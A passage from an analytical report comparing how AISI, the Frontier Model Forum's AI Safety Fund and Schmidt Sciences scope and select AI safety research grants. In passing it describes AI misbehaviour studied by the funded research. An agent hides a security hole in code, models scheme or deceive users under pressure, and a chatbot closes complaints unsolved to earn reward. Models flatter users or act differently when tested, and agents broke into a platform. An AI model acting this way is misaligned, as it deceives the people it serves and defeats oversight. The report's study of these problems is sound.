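AISI launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 and the Alignment Project in July. Their scope was almost as open as that of the Systemic Safety Grants, but AISI now published a list of the research it most wanted, and its researchers helped shortlisted applicants rework their proposals. Both programmes also covered work on the models themselves, which AISI had tried to keep out of the systemic grants.

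This approach is easiest to justify for researchers from other fields. For example, a cryptographer may know how to check a long computation without repeating it and suspect that the technique could help people check an AI system's work. She may not find her question in a call that names only a few. If the call covers everything, she has to guess which version of her idea would be useful, and a panel may reject it because she doesn't know the related research. She can use published priorities to decide which problem to aim at, and an AISI researcher can point out the gaps before the panel reads her proposal.

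Another reason for open scope is uncertainty about which approaches will work. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough. He doesn't think any single approach to alignment is very likely to work. If he is right, a funder should spread its money over many approaches, including some its own staff would not have thought of.

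### The Challenge Fund's four priorities

The Challenge Fund had £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists its four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* draws on AISI's guide for applicants to describe safeguards as protections against people misusing AI, and control as designing and testing procedures that stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Societal resilience was also the subject of the earlier systemic grants.

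Official texts differ on how firmly AISI meant to keep to these areas. AISI said on its grants page that it was "particularly interested" in them but also welcomed other innovative topics, and its formal challenge statement asked only that research fall within the institute's remit. In the UK government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers said the fund would focus on four challenges and did not invite other topics. In a Contracts Finder notice, the UK government (2025) said the money was for addressing gaps "identified in AISI's priority research areas" but also welcomed other topics.

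So a researcher with an unlisted idea could apply, but might not have realised she was eligible. She would also have started at a disadvantage, since a stated preference for some topics gives reviewers a reason to choose a proposal on one of those topics over an equally good one on another.

The two-stage selection could take about ten weeks, but shortlisted applicants spent only about two of those weeks working on the full application with their research sponsor from AISI. That is long enough to adjust a research plan but probably not to redesign one.

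AISI took applications continuously, so it could change the call while it was open. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, published three months after the launch, reported over a hundred applications and introduced a new version of the priorities that followed AISI's own research agenda more closely. People who applied in July therefore worked from a different list than those who applied in March. AISI also held a webinar where its research teams told applicants which areas interested them most. The new priorities and the webinar probably helped applicants, but they also moved an open call closer to AISI's own interests.

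The government promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks, which UKAuthority took to mean 12 weeks from each submission. AISI does not appear to have published any awards. The Contracts Finder notice lists none, although officials edited it in October 2025, almost three months after the fund closed. AISI may have made grants without announcing them, but until it names the recipients, outsiders cannot check whether it funded any projects on unlisted topics.

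### One application, many funders

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a much larger programme, the Alignment Project, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. It started with over £15 million and nine partners, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Each project could receive up to £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's limit. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital to companies.

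AISI ran a single application process for all the partners, but each grant agreement was between the winner's institution and whichever funder or funders paid. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI told applicants that only some of the funders would accept companies and that limits on publishing results might depend on where the money came from. It recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. AISI gave no reason for the difference, but the government's financial year may explain it, since AISI planned to decide in November and the financial year ends in March. The coalition probably allowed longer projects than AISI could easily have funded alone.

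The partners did not have to find and assess the projects. OpenAI joined in February 2026, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that it did so because AISI already had a selection process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

AISI did not fully control the selection, however. It told applicants in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. In principle, a proposal could satisfy AISI and still not find a funder.

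### Two questions, sorted by discipline

A project was in scope if it addressed how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. For example, if a company uses an AI agent to write software, a researcher working on prevention might build a monitor that catches the agent hiding a security hole in the code. A researcher working on design would try to train an agent that has no tendency to hide one.

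AISI listed more specific problems under these questions, grouped by discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant part. It also accepted projects that addressed one of the main questions without matching any listed problem. AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggested looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control.

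When applicants asked how open the scope was, AISI said it would consider policy studies, research on vision models, and work on new threats as well as on defences. Data privacy and hardware security were acceptable topics if applicants linked them to AI safety. One person noted that the two main questions were much broader than the listed areas and asked whether AISI was likely to fund only the latter. AISI replied that it wanted proposals to fit its priorities but was open to innovative topics, without saying how likely it was to fund work outside the listed areas.

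The application form was stricter than these answers. Every applicant had to choose the priority area their proposal mostly focused on, so someone with an unlisted idea had to submit it under a listed one.

*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, but it seems to have leaned towards theory. On the programme's website, AISI quotes two of its seven expert advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praising the Alignment Project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. NSF wanted something similar, but AISI did not require a guarantee from every applicant.

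The agenda also gave detailed subproblems and references for some fields and very little for others, mostly because AISI's team and its collaborators had worked in only some of them. AISI asked applicants not to treat the level of detail as a sign of importance, but it is still easier to write a good proposal on a problem that someone has already broken into parts.

### What the research sponsors did

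The first application consisted mainly of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI's research sponsors reviewed these forms against five criteria, all of which a proposal had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether the results would be tangible and usable) and the team's ability to deliver.

AISI then paired each shortlisted applicant with a sponsor who knew the subject, and gave them about four weeks to work together, twice as long as in the Challenge Fund. The sponsor could question the scope and methods, point out risks and help match the budget to the research. Before the applicant submitted the full proposal, the sponsor checked that it met the programme's standards. If the project won funding, the two would typically continue to talk once a month.

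Sponsors had no seat on the final panel and were not allowed to tell applicants the result. AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", a reasonable concern because anyone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

But by then AISI's researchers had done most of the selecting. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60.

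| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Who made the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Outside reviewers |
| Challenge Fund | Over 100 in the first three months | Not published | Not published | AISI |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | AISI's research sponsors |

In the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage, and an independent panel then rejected only two in five of the rest. The panel is a weaker check because it sees only the proposals AISI has already selected. In the earlier systemic grants, outsiders made the first cut and AISI chose the winners.

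AISI's timetable also gave the sponsors only one week between the 10 September deadline and the results. If every applicant had used the full word limits, the sponsors would have had nearly a million words to read, though they could start on the forms that came in early.

This weakens the argument about researchers from other fields. The cryptographer would get help only if her short first form passed a quick review, and her unfamiliarity with the field would show most in that form. If AISI rejected her, she would get no individual feedback. Individual advice before the first deadline could have reduced the problem, but AISI couldn't have given it to 800 people. It did hold a public webinar and publish answers to general questions.

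### What the money pays for

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* places the 60 projects in eight countries, far fewer than the 42 that applicants came from. The range of disciplines is wider and, according to AISI, includes mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism and information design, which studies how to set rules, and decide who knows what, so that people with their own interests still produce a good result. In an auction, for example, the rules determine whether bidders gain by being honest about what they would pay. The team is modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. It is also studying "memory design". Developers can build an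 AI system that forgets a price it has overheard, which gives the people who write the rules an option they have not had with human negotiators, who can't choose to forget.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many settings that fit the training data they will reach. Some of these models may behave well only because that was the simplest way to do well in training. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, to follow a known probability distribution. Researchers could then work out in advance which kinds of solution are likely, and perhaps steer training towards the ones they want. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale.

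The Stanford project also shows what AISI gave up by not excluding work on capabilities in its application guidance. The researchers will test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance, which would be useful to any AI company. NSF and Schmidt Sciences both exclude capabilities work from their calls. The Stanford team could probably have satisfied either funder, because its main aim is predictability, but it would have had to argue that its project qualified.

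AISI's other featured project is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says its advisers guide the programme's direction and research focus, and it told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. AISI has not explained how it handled this case, which makes it harder to judge how well the policy worked. The field has so few senior researchers that good advisers will often want grants too.

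### From £15 million to £27 million

In a November 2025 social media post, Irving (2025) wrote that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 very promising ones, which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. He asked whether anyone wanted to help fill it.

By 20 February 2026 the coalition had raised another £12 million. The new partners included OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which was nearly half of the new money and a fifth of the total.

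OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the programme could fund. AISI had drawn up the shortlist months before OpenAI announced its contribution, which supports this claim at least for the shortlist. There is a separate dispute over whether AI developers should pay for research on their own products at all.

Official pages describe the status of the £27 million differently. In February, both AISI and the government described it as "available" for alignment research. By August, AISI had written on the programme's site that the funders "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. If they had awarded all of it, a second round would need new contributions.

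Irving's figures suggest some money may have been left in February. The original £15 million plus his funding gap comes to between £28 million and £32 million for about 100 projects, or roughly £300,000 each. At that price, 60 projects would have cost about £18 million. This estimate is rough because the winning projects may have cost more than the rest, and the totals may include computing credits. The change from "60" to "over 60" projects could also mean the coalition made a few more grants after February.

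### The second round

When AISI announced the winners, it told researchers that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. The government said the same in its press release. By August, however, AISI had announced on the programme's site that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, without giving a reason.

AISI had lost some of the people who ran the first round, which probably contributed. Irving left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start an alignment research non-profit there but continued to advise AISI. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of the new organisation, lists two more members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among the founders. Others from the team were to join them.

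Departures like these would hurt the Alignment Project more than most grant programmes. A funder that relies on outside reviewers can run a call with a few good administrators, but AISI needed alignment researchers to read 800 forms and then advise 101 applicants. Even one day of help for each shortlisted applicant would have taken five people working full-time for the four weeks.

Other explanations are possible. The government announced in July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which may have delayed new commitments. AISI may also have been short of money if the first round used up the £27 million, since the Treasury did not promise it an additional £120 million until October.

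The founders of Resolution now want to pursue many approaches inside one large organisation, each with a fairly independent director. They argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will get through very few rounds of discussion first. This is a serious criticism of spreading money over 60 separate teams, particularly from people who helped to do it. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, about three to four times what the Alignment Project had for all its grants. But their organisation plans to hire mostly experienced researchers, and they acknowledge that it may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. An economist or physicist who is new to alignment and wants to stay at a university would still need a grant.

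AISI told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals in future rounds. More than 700 applications did not lead to a grant, and AISI does not appear to have opened another call by October 2026. It had also announced further phases of the Systemic Safety Grants that apparently never opened, so researchers have good reason not to plan around the next programme until it opens.

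## Narrow calls on named risks: the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

AISI's programmes were open to almost any promising idea about AI safety. The AI Safety Fund instead published short calls on specific risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Some of its donors build AI models, and since 2025 their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, has run the fund, which makes the fund's independence harder to defend.

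### The case for naming the risk

AI developers are well placed to know which safety tests are missing, because they have promised to manage risks that they can't yet measure well. In a 2024 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum noted that all its members had signed commitments at the AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework, which describes how a company will handle the most serious risks. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It can't keep that promise without a test for that ability. Its staff will soon notice if no good test exists, but a university researcher might not.

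A small fund also has to concentrate on a few topics. If the AI Safety Fund had spread its $10 million or so over every topic AISI welcomed, it might have paid for only one project on each. When three or four teams work on the same risk, researchers can compare methods and notice when results disagree. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety and other science, has come to a similar view. It said it was replacing general applications with targeted calls, with "fewer, sharper questions, backed by more meaningful funding," in a notice copied by the grants directory Granted AI.

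Some developers leave their list of topics open. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to researchers who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company suggests topics but calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". It can be less strict about topics because a poor choice costs it far less than a grant of half a million dollars would.

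The main weakness of the case for narrow calls is that developers know most about the gaps they have already run into. OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, concedes that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, and wants outside teams to explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them suggest tests they would use soon, but not to let them set the direction of the whole field.

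### From invited grants to open calls

The four AI companies launched the fund in October 2023 with philanthropic partners. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists these partners as the McGovern and Packard foundations, Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), a repost of the companies' joint announcement, the fund's main purpose was to improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These included red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

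The companies promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first open calls came more than a year later. In the meantime, the Meridian Institute, which then ran the fund, made grants by invitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts this first round at $4 million for 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. The recipients worked on evaluations of biological risk, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

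The Frontier Model Forum said the fund would support research only on deployed models. Outsiders can usually get access to these, so projects could start without special permission. But the rule excluded models that companies were still testing internally, where a new dangerous capability would appear first.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two results of the first round. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on how to fix problems in virus experiments. Many of the problems that defeat beginners in a laboratory are practical, so the questions include original photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged around the steps an attacker would have to take. Developers can use these prompts to find the step where a model helps most and put their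 safeguards there.

### What the three calls asked for

The fund opened its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls on 18 November 2024 and a call on AI agents four weeks later.

| Call | Suggested topics | Maximum grant | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Hiding weapons work from oversight; biological design software; AI research assistants; access to pathogens; removing dangerous knowledge from models; safeguards that resist tampering | $600,000 | 20 January 2025 |
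| Cybersecurity | AI's ability to carry out attacks; how much AI helps people attack or defend; manipulation of people, such as phishing; forecasts of AI's impact | $600,000 | 20 January 2025 |
| AI agents | Agent identity; accountability in organisations; unexpected behaviour; oversight that keeps up with more capable agents; authentication of AI-generated media | $500,000 | 31 January 2025 |

The Forum later described synthetic content as one of the calls' subjects, but it was only the last of five topics in the call on agents.

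The calls limited applicants to a particular risk but left them fairly free to choose their research question. In its biosecurity call, for instance, the AI Safety Fund listed topics as examples and welcomed others in the same area. A proposal on an unlisted topic in biological weapons was therefore eligible, but a proposal about AI in courts was not, however good it was.

The AI Safety Fund gave detailed instructions for some topics. In *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), it asked for "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task alone and with AI. It wanted participants with relevant backgrounds and skills, and comparison groups that might have internet access or expert coaching instead of AI. These groups matter because a beginner who does better with a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine. Applicants still had to choose the task and recruit participants,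 but the fund had ruled out the weakest study designs.

All projects had to finish within a year. The AI Safety Fund accepted applications from academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies. According to its website, it supported researchers "across the globe". Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign the grant agreement. People without a record in the field could win a grant if their project was unusually promising and well scoped, particularly if they had named expert advisers.

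Reviewers applied eight criteria, which the calls did not weight. Two are hard to satisfy together, because the fund preferred projects to release their results under open-source licences but also wanted a plan for handling dangerous findings. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information that would help someone make one, so the fund let applicants justify restricted access. Nemesys had already faced this problem in the first round, when its bacterial prompts had to go through a review for hazardous information before publication.

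### What the fund chose

The fund received over 100 proposals and chose 11, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants totaled more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. The Forum did not say which call each winner had answered, so the matches below are inferred from the project titles.

| Grantee | Subject | Closest call and topic |
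|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Biosecurity: several topics |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Biosecurity: research assistants |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of protein-based threats | Biosecurity: no exact match |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Biosecurity or AI agents |
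| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Cybersecurity: uplift studies |
| Nemesys Insights | An "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and an uplift study | Cybersecurity: attacks and uplift |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity: attacks |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents | AI agents: oversight |
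| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | AI agents: oversight |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | AI agents: unexpected behaviour |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Unclear |

Most of the funded projects are close to a topic the fund had listed. The title of Morgan State's project is nearly a definition of an uplift study. Apollo's project on scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, also fits well, because the fund had asked for ways to detect agents operating outside safe limits. The calls largely did what narrow calls should and produced several projects on each of the main risks.

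But the fund did not get everything it asked for. No project title mentions AI-generated media, although the Forum lists synthetic content among the risks that the round addresses. Also missing are agent identity and the two safeguards in the biosecurity call, removing dangerous knowledge and resisting tampering. Roughly eight of the 11 projects seem to measure or analyse a risk rather than reduce it. This could reflect the fund's original focus on evaluations or a shortage of good proposals on safeguards. The subjects of the rejected proposals would help show which explanation is right, but the Forum has not published them.

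SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in both rounds. Few groups have the right expertise, and a funder has good reason to return to a team that delivered a useful test. But a narrow call is likely to keep rewarding the same few specialists unless the funder actively looks for new ones. Morgan State, a historically black university in Baltimore, is less well known in AI safety than most of the other grantees.

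Selection was also slow. The Forum made the awards in November 2025, about ten months after the deadlines, and announced them on 11 December. This is a serious delay for one-year projects on frontier models, since developers may replace a model before researchers receive the money to study it. The change of administrator probably caused some of the delay.

### The money that is left

The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but it has not said what counts as a bottleneck or how much money remains. Its annual report describes a $12 million fund, and the two rounds cost about $9.2 million. That would leave up to $2.8 million before running costs, enough for about six more grants the size of the latest ones. However, the executive director writes in the same report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through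 the fund, so less than $2 million may be left.

With so little money, another open call might waste more of researchers' time than it is worth. If 100 teams each spent a week on a proposal, they would together spend about two working years competing for a handful of grants. The Forum could instead decide which test it needs and look for a team to build it.

The Forum has already worked this way outside the fund. With Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, it paid for a laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners complete a multi-step biological procedure. One group had an AI model and the other had only the internet. The two funders chose the question and basic design before announcing the study, so it was narrower than anything in the three calls.

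The fund appears to have made no further awards. In August 2026, the December announcement was still the latest news on the Frontier Model Forum's page for the fund.

### Should developers choose who studies their products?

A company that helps choose who examines it has an interest in the result. It might avoid researchers who have embarrassed it before, or it could influence the research without rejecting any critic, by funding excellent work on some risks and none on others. The fund's three calls cover dangerous uses of AI and the behaviour of AI agents. None of the listed topics covers whether companies keep their safety promises or cut testing when a competitor is about to release a model. The fund's technical purpose may explain this, but the choice of topics matters more when calls are narrow, because researchers who think the funder has missed something can't apply to study it.

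The fund began with some protection against this. Meridian administered it independently, with advice from a committee that included outside experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The conflict-of-interest policy applied to applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), like the other two calls, described the fund as "independent of its funders". It added that critical views of the funders would not prevent a proposal from winning. This promise is useful but limited, since a reviewer who dislikes a critic can give the proposal a low score.

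Meridian then ran out of money. On 12 May, a few weeks before the date the Forum gives, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close, citing a decline in available work and the poor funding climate for American non-profits. Nothing suggests that the AI companies pushed it out.

Still, the change removed the fund's main safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's website used to state that Meridian administered the fund "independently". The Forum's *Our mission* explains that member companies finance it through fees and that their representatives sit on its operating board. The six board members in the 2025 annual report come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most work in policy or public affairs.

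It is unclear how much the Forum influenced the second round. Applicants submitted their proposals months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian's reviewers may already have ranked them. The annual report says that the Forum "awarded" the grants, while the announcement of the winners mentions only "a rigorous review process". Neither document identifies the reviewers or who made the final decision, or says whether the advisory committee and the conflict-of-interest policy remained in place after the move.

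The best reply to the objection is in the notice about the transfer on the fund's website, which presents the Forum's close connection to developers as an advantage because the Forum can match research money to new safety priorities. This is a good argument for letting developers suggest topics, but it does not show that their association should also pick the researchers, since a company can tell a fund which test it needs without scoring the applicants.

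The list of winners offers some reassurance that the fund was not trying to avoid awkward findings. Apollo Research had already published a paper showing that language models can deceive their users under pressure, and the fund recommended that paper to applicants in its biosecurity call. It then paid Apollo for a monitor to detect scheming. But this is weak evidence without the names of the applicants the fund rejected.

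OpenAI's assurance that its gift to the Alignment Project did not affect the selection is more convincing, because AISI, a separate body, ran the process. That gift was larger than the AI Safety Fund's entire second round. NSF likewise allowed its private partners only to observe. An organisation that hopes for another gift may still be reluctant to annoy the donor, but both arrangements put someone other than the donors in charge of choosing the winners, as the AI Safety Fund did under Meridian.

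Doing without money linked to AI companies would be harder, because a fund that refused all of it might have very little to give away. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. She wrote that the next wave of such funding was waiting on AI companies' stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, are also heavily exposed to AI.

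Keeping donors out of the selection is much easier. The Forum could hire another outside administrator for the remaining grants or, more cheaply, name its reviewers and publish the rules they follow when an applicant has criticised a member company.

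## A research agenda as the scope: Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences wrote a long research agenda, with references to dozens of papers, and made it the scope of its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call, whereas the AI Safety Fund described most of its suggested topics in a few lines. Applicants to the Schmidt call did not have to answer any particular question in the agenda, but they had to show that their project would advance the scientific aim of the section it fell under.

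### The case for a detailed agenda

Like the Alignment Project's published priorities, an agenda lets researchers see what the funder wants before they write anything. They would learn very little from the term "AI safety" alone. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), an early draft of its agenda, warns that the term is not well defined.

An agenda can also help separate projects build on each other. Schmidt Sciences complains in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated and that remedies often fail on other models. If one team finds a reliable way to measure a failure, another can use it to test a remedy.

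The foundation funds this research at universities and non-profits because it thinks companies have too little commercial reason to do enough of it. Alur and colleagues take the same view in their workshop report.

### The three aims

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, compares frontier AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing power and hope that desirable properties will emerge.

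One aim is to explain and forecast misalignment, in particular why models that seem well behaved in training fail in new situations. Sometimes a developer rewards the wrong thing. A company might reward a support chatbot for closing complaints quickly, and the chatbot might learn to close them unsolved. In other cases, the training data are consistent with more than one rule. If every customer in the data who deserved a refund also asked politely, the chatbot may learn to refund anyone who asks politely.

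The foundation also wants tests good enough to support real decisions, and training methods that change what a model learns as well as what it says.

The remaining aim concerns systems that people can't easily check, either because a system is better than they are at the task or because many systems are interacting. One proposed method, debate, has models argue in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that spotting a bad argument is easier than finding the right answer. Most research on such methods has been theoretical, and the foundation wants experiments that show when they work and fail.

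Schmidt Sciences lists 38 sets of questions under these aims. One set, "Abstraction and proxy collapse", is about models that learn a stand-in for the intended goal, such as winning users' approval instead of helping them. During training, the two goals usually lead to the same behavior, because people tend to approve of helpful answers. But if a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, a model that has learned to seek approval will praise the plan instead of pointing out its problems.

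The foundation asks when training produces such stand-ins, whether researchers can detect them inside the model, and how to design training that preserves the distinction. A study that only counted how often chatbots flatter their users would not answer any of these questions. The questions are much more specific than the two main questions of the Alignment Project. They are less prescriptive than the AI Safety Fund's instructions for uplift studies, which specified even the comparison groups, because researchers can still choose the model, the stand-in and the method.

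The agenda ends with nine exclusions, including policy and governance, watermarking and other ways to authenticate content, safeguards such as input and output filters, and jailbreak searches unconnected to the basic science of robustness. The Challenge Fund had sought work on safeguards, and the AI Safety Fund had sought work on authentication, but both calls had closed by 2026.

### Large grants for a few questions

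The Science of Trustworthy AI call had two tiers, both for projects of one to three years. Tier 1 offered up to $1 million, and Tier 2 offered $1 million to $5 million or more. Researchers could apply to both and submit several proposals to each, whereas NSF had limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline.

Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals that could change "what the field believes is possible". A grant of $5 million over three years comes to about $1.7 million a year, enough to hire research engineers as well as students. The foundation also offered computing time, help from professional software engineers and credits for companies' models.

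Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several principal investigators and laboratories, and considered grouping projects on the oversight of superhuman systems to speed up experiments. Favoring teams makes sense for research that is too expensive for one laboratory, but it puts a single researcher with an unusual idea at a disadvantage. Large teams also tend to give every member a topic, which the foundation tried to prevent by telling applicants, especially at Tier 2, to take a clear stand on a few core questions and pursue them deeply. At Tier 2 it also prioritized projects that were a primary focus for the lead investigator, which should discourage well-known professors from merely lending their names.

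The foundation's staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on six criteria: fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost effectiveness. For impact, applicants needed a plausible argument that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI. NSF's reviewers could credit any benefit to society, so a project on safer delivery drones could have done well there but would probably have failed at Schmidt Sciences.

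Unusually, the foundation also published common reasons why proposals fail. Some lack a core focus, or describe vague methods ("we will explore…") instead of specific experiments, analyses and baselines. Others don't say what would happen if the project succeeded, or what researchers would learn if it failed. The foundation turns down new benchmarks, tools and evaluations that come without a credible argument for their validity, which is probably the hardest of these faults to fix.

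### What a new benchmark needs

A validity argument explains why a test result means what researchers say it means. If a team proposed to measure a model's honesty with 1,000 factual questions, the foundation would want the team to address three problems.

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the right property. A model that gives a wrong answer may be dishonest or may simply not know, so the team would need evidence that the model knew the right answer.
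- **Predictive validity** is whether scores predict behaviour in actual use. A model might be honest about capital cities and still tell an anxious patient what he wants to hear.
- **Robustness under optimisation pressure** is whether the test still works once people train models to do well on it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The team could address the last problem by training a model to pass the test while remaining dishonest elsewhere, then checking whether the test still detects the dishonesty. Schmidt Sciences encourages this kind of controlled experiment in its agenda.

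The demand is reasonable because benchmarks are easy to produce, and a bad one can do more harm than none if people rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. But predictive validity is hard to show for dangers that have not yet occurred, since there is no real-world behaviour to compare with the scores. The foundation lists as an open question what evidence is needed to rely on an evaluation outside the settings in which researchers tested it, so applicants had to offer at least a partial answer to that question. They needed only a credible argument, though, and a team could provide one by saying which results would prove its test wrong.

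### A narrower call on deception

The agenda excludes projects solely about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The foundation ran a separate pilot call for those, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million and a deadline nine days after the main call's. In the pilot, it asked whether interpretability researchers can detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models' reasoning to eliminate it.

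It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. By this definition, a chatbot is deceptive if it internally represents the right date but gives another, but not if it gives a wrong date by mistake. The definition also covers expressing false confidence, leaving out information the model internally represents as relevant, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence.

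The foundation wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect lies from a model's internal activity. To persuade the foundation, they would have to show that the probe catches lies that someone would miss by only reading the model's answers or asking it follow-up questions.

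The foundation also invited negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability. Few funders ask for evidence against the approach they are paying for. The request makes sense here because the foundation said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment, and it would want to know whether a simpler method worked better before investing more.

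Deception detectors are hard to test because researchers need cases in which they already know that a model is deceiving someone, and a detector tuned on familiar cases may miss new ones. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams that the foundation planned to address this. The blue teams have to find deceptive behaviours without knowing in advance what they are.

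This call was much narrower than the main one, although the foundation again said that proposals need not match its topics word for word. A study of how language models do arithmetic would probably have fitted neither call, because it is purely about interpretability and does not address deception. A researcher who used interpretability as one tool among several could apply to the main call, where the foundation asks when changing a model's internal features works better than ordinary training.

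Because the question is narrow, every team is trying to beat the same kind of baseline, and the foundation should be able to tell whether the approach works. Drawing a single conclusion from projects spread over 38 sets of questions would be much harder.

### The joint call on many agents

In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in the call on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on cooperation by AI systems, and ARIA is a UK government research agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the call. Grants were up to $300,000 for exploratory research and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Projects could last one or two years.

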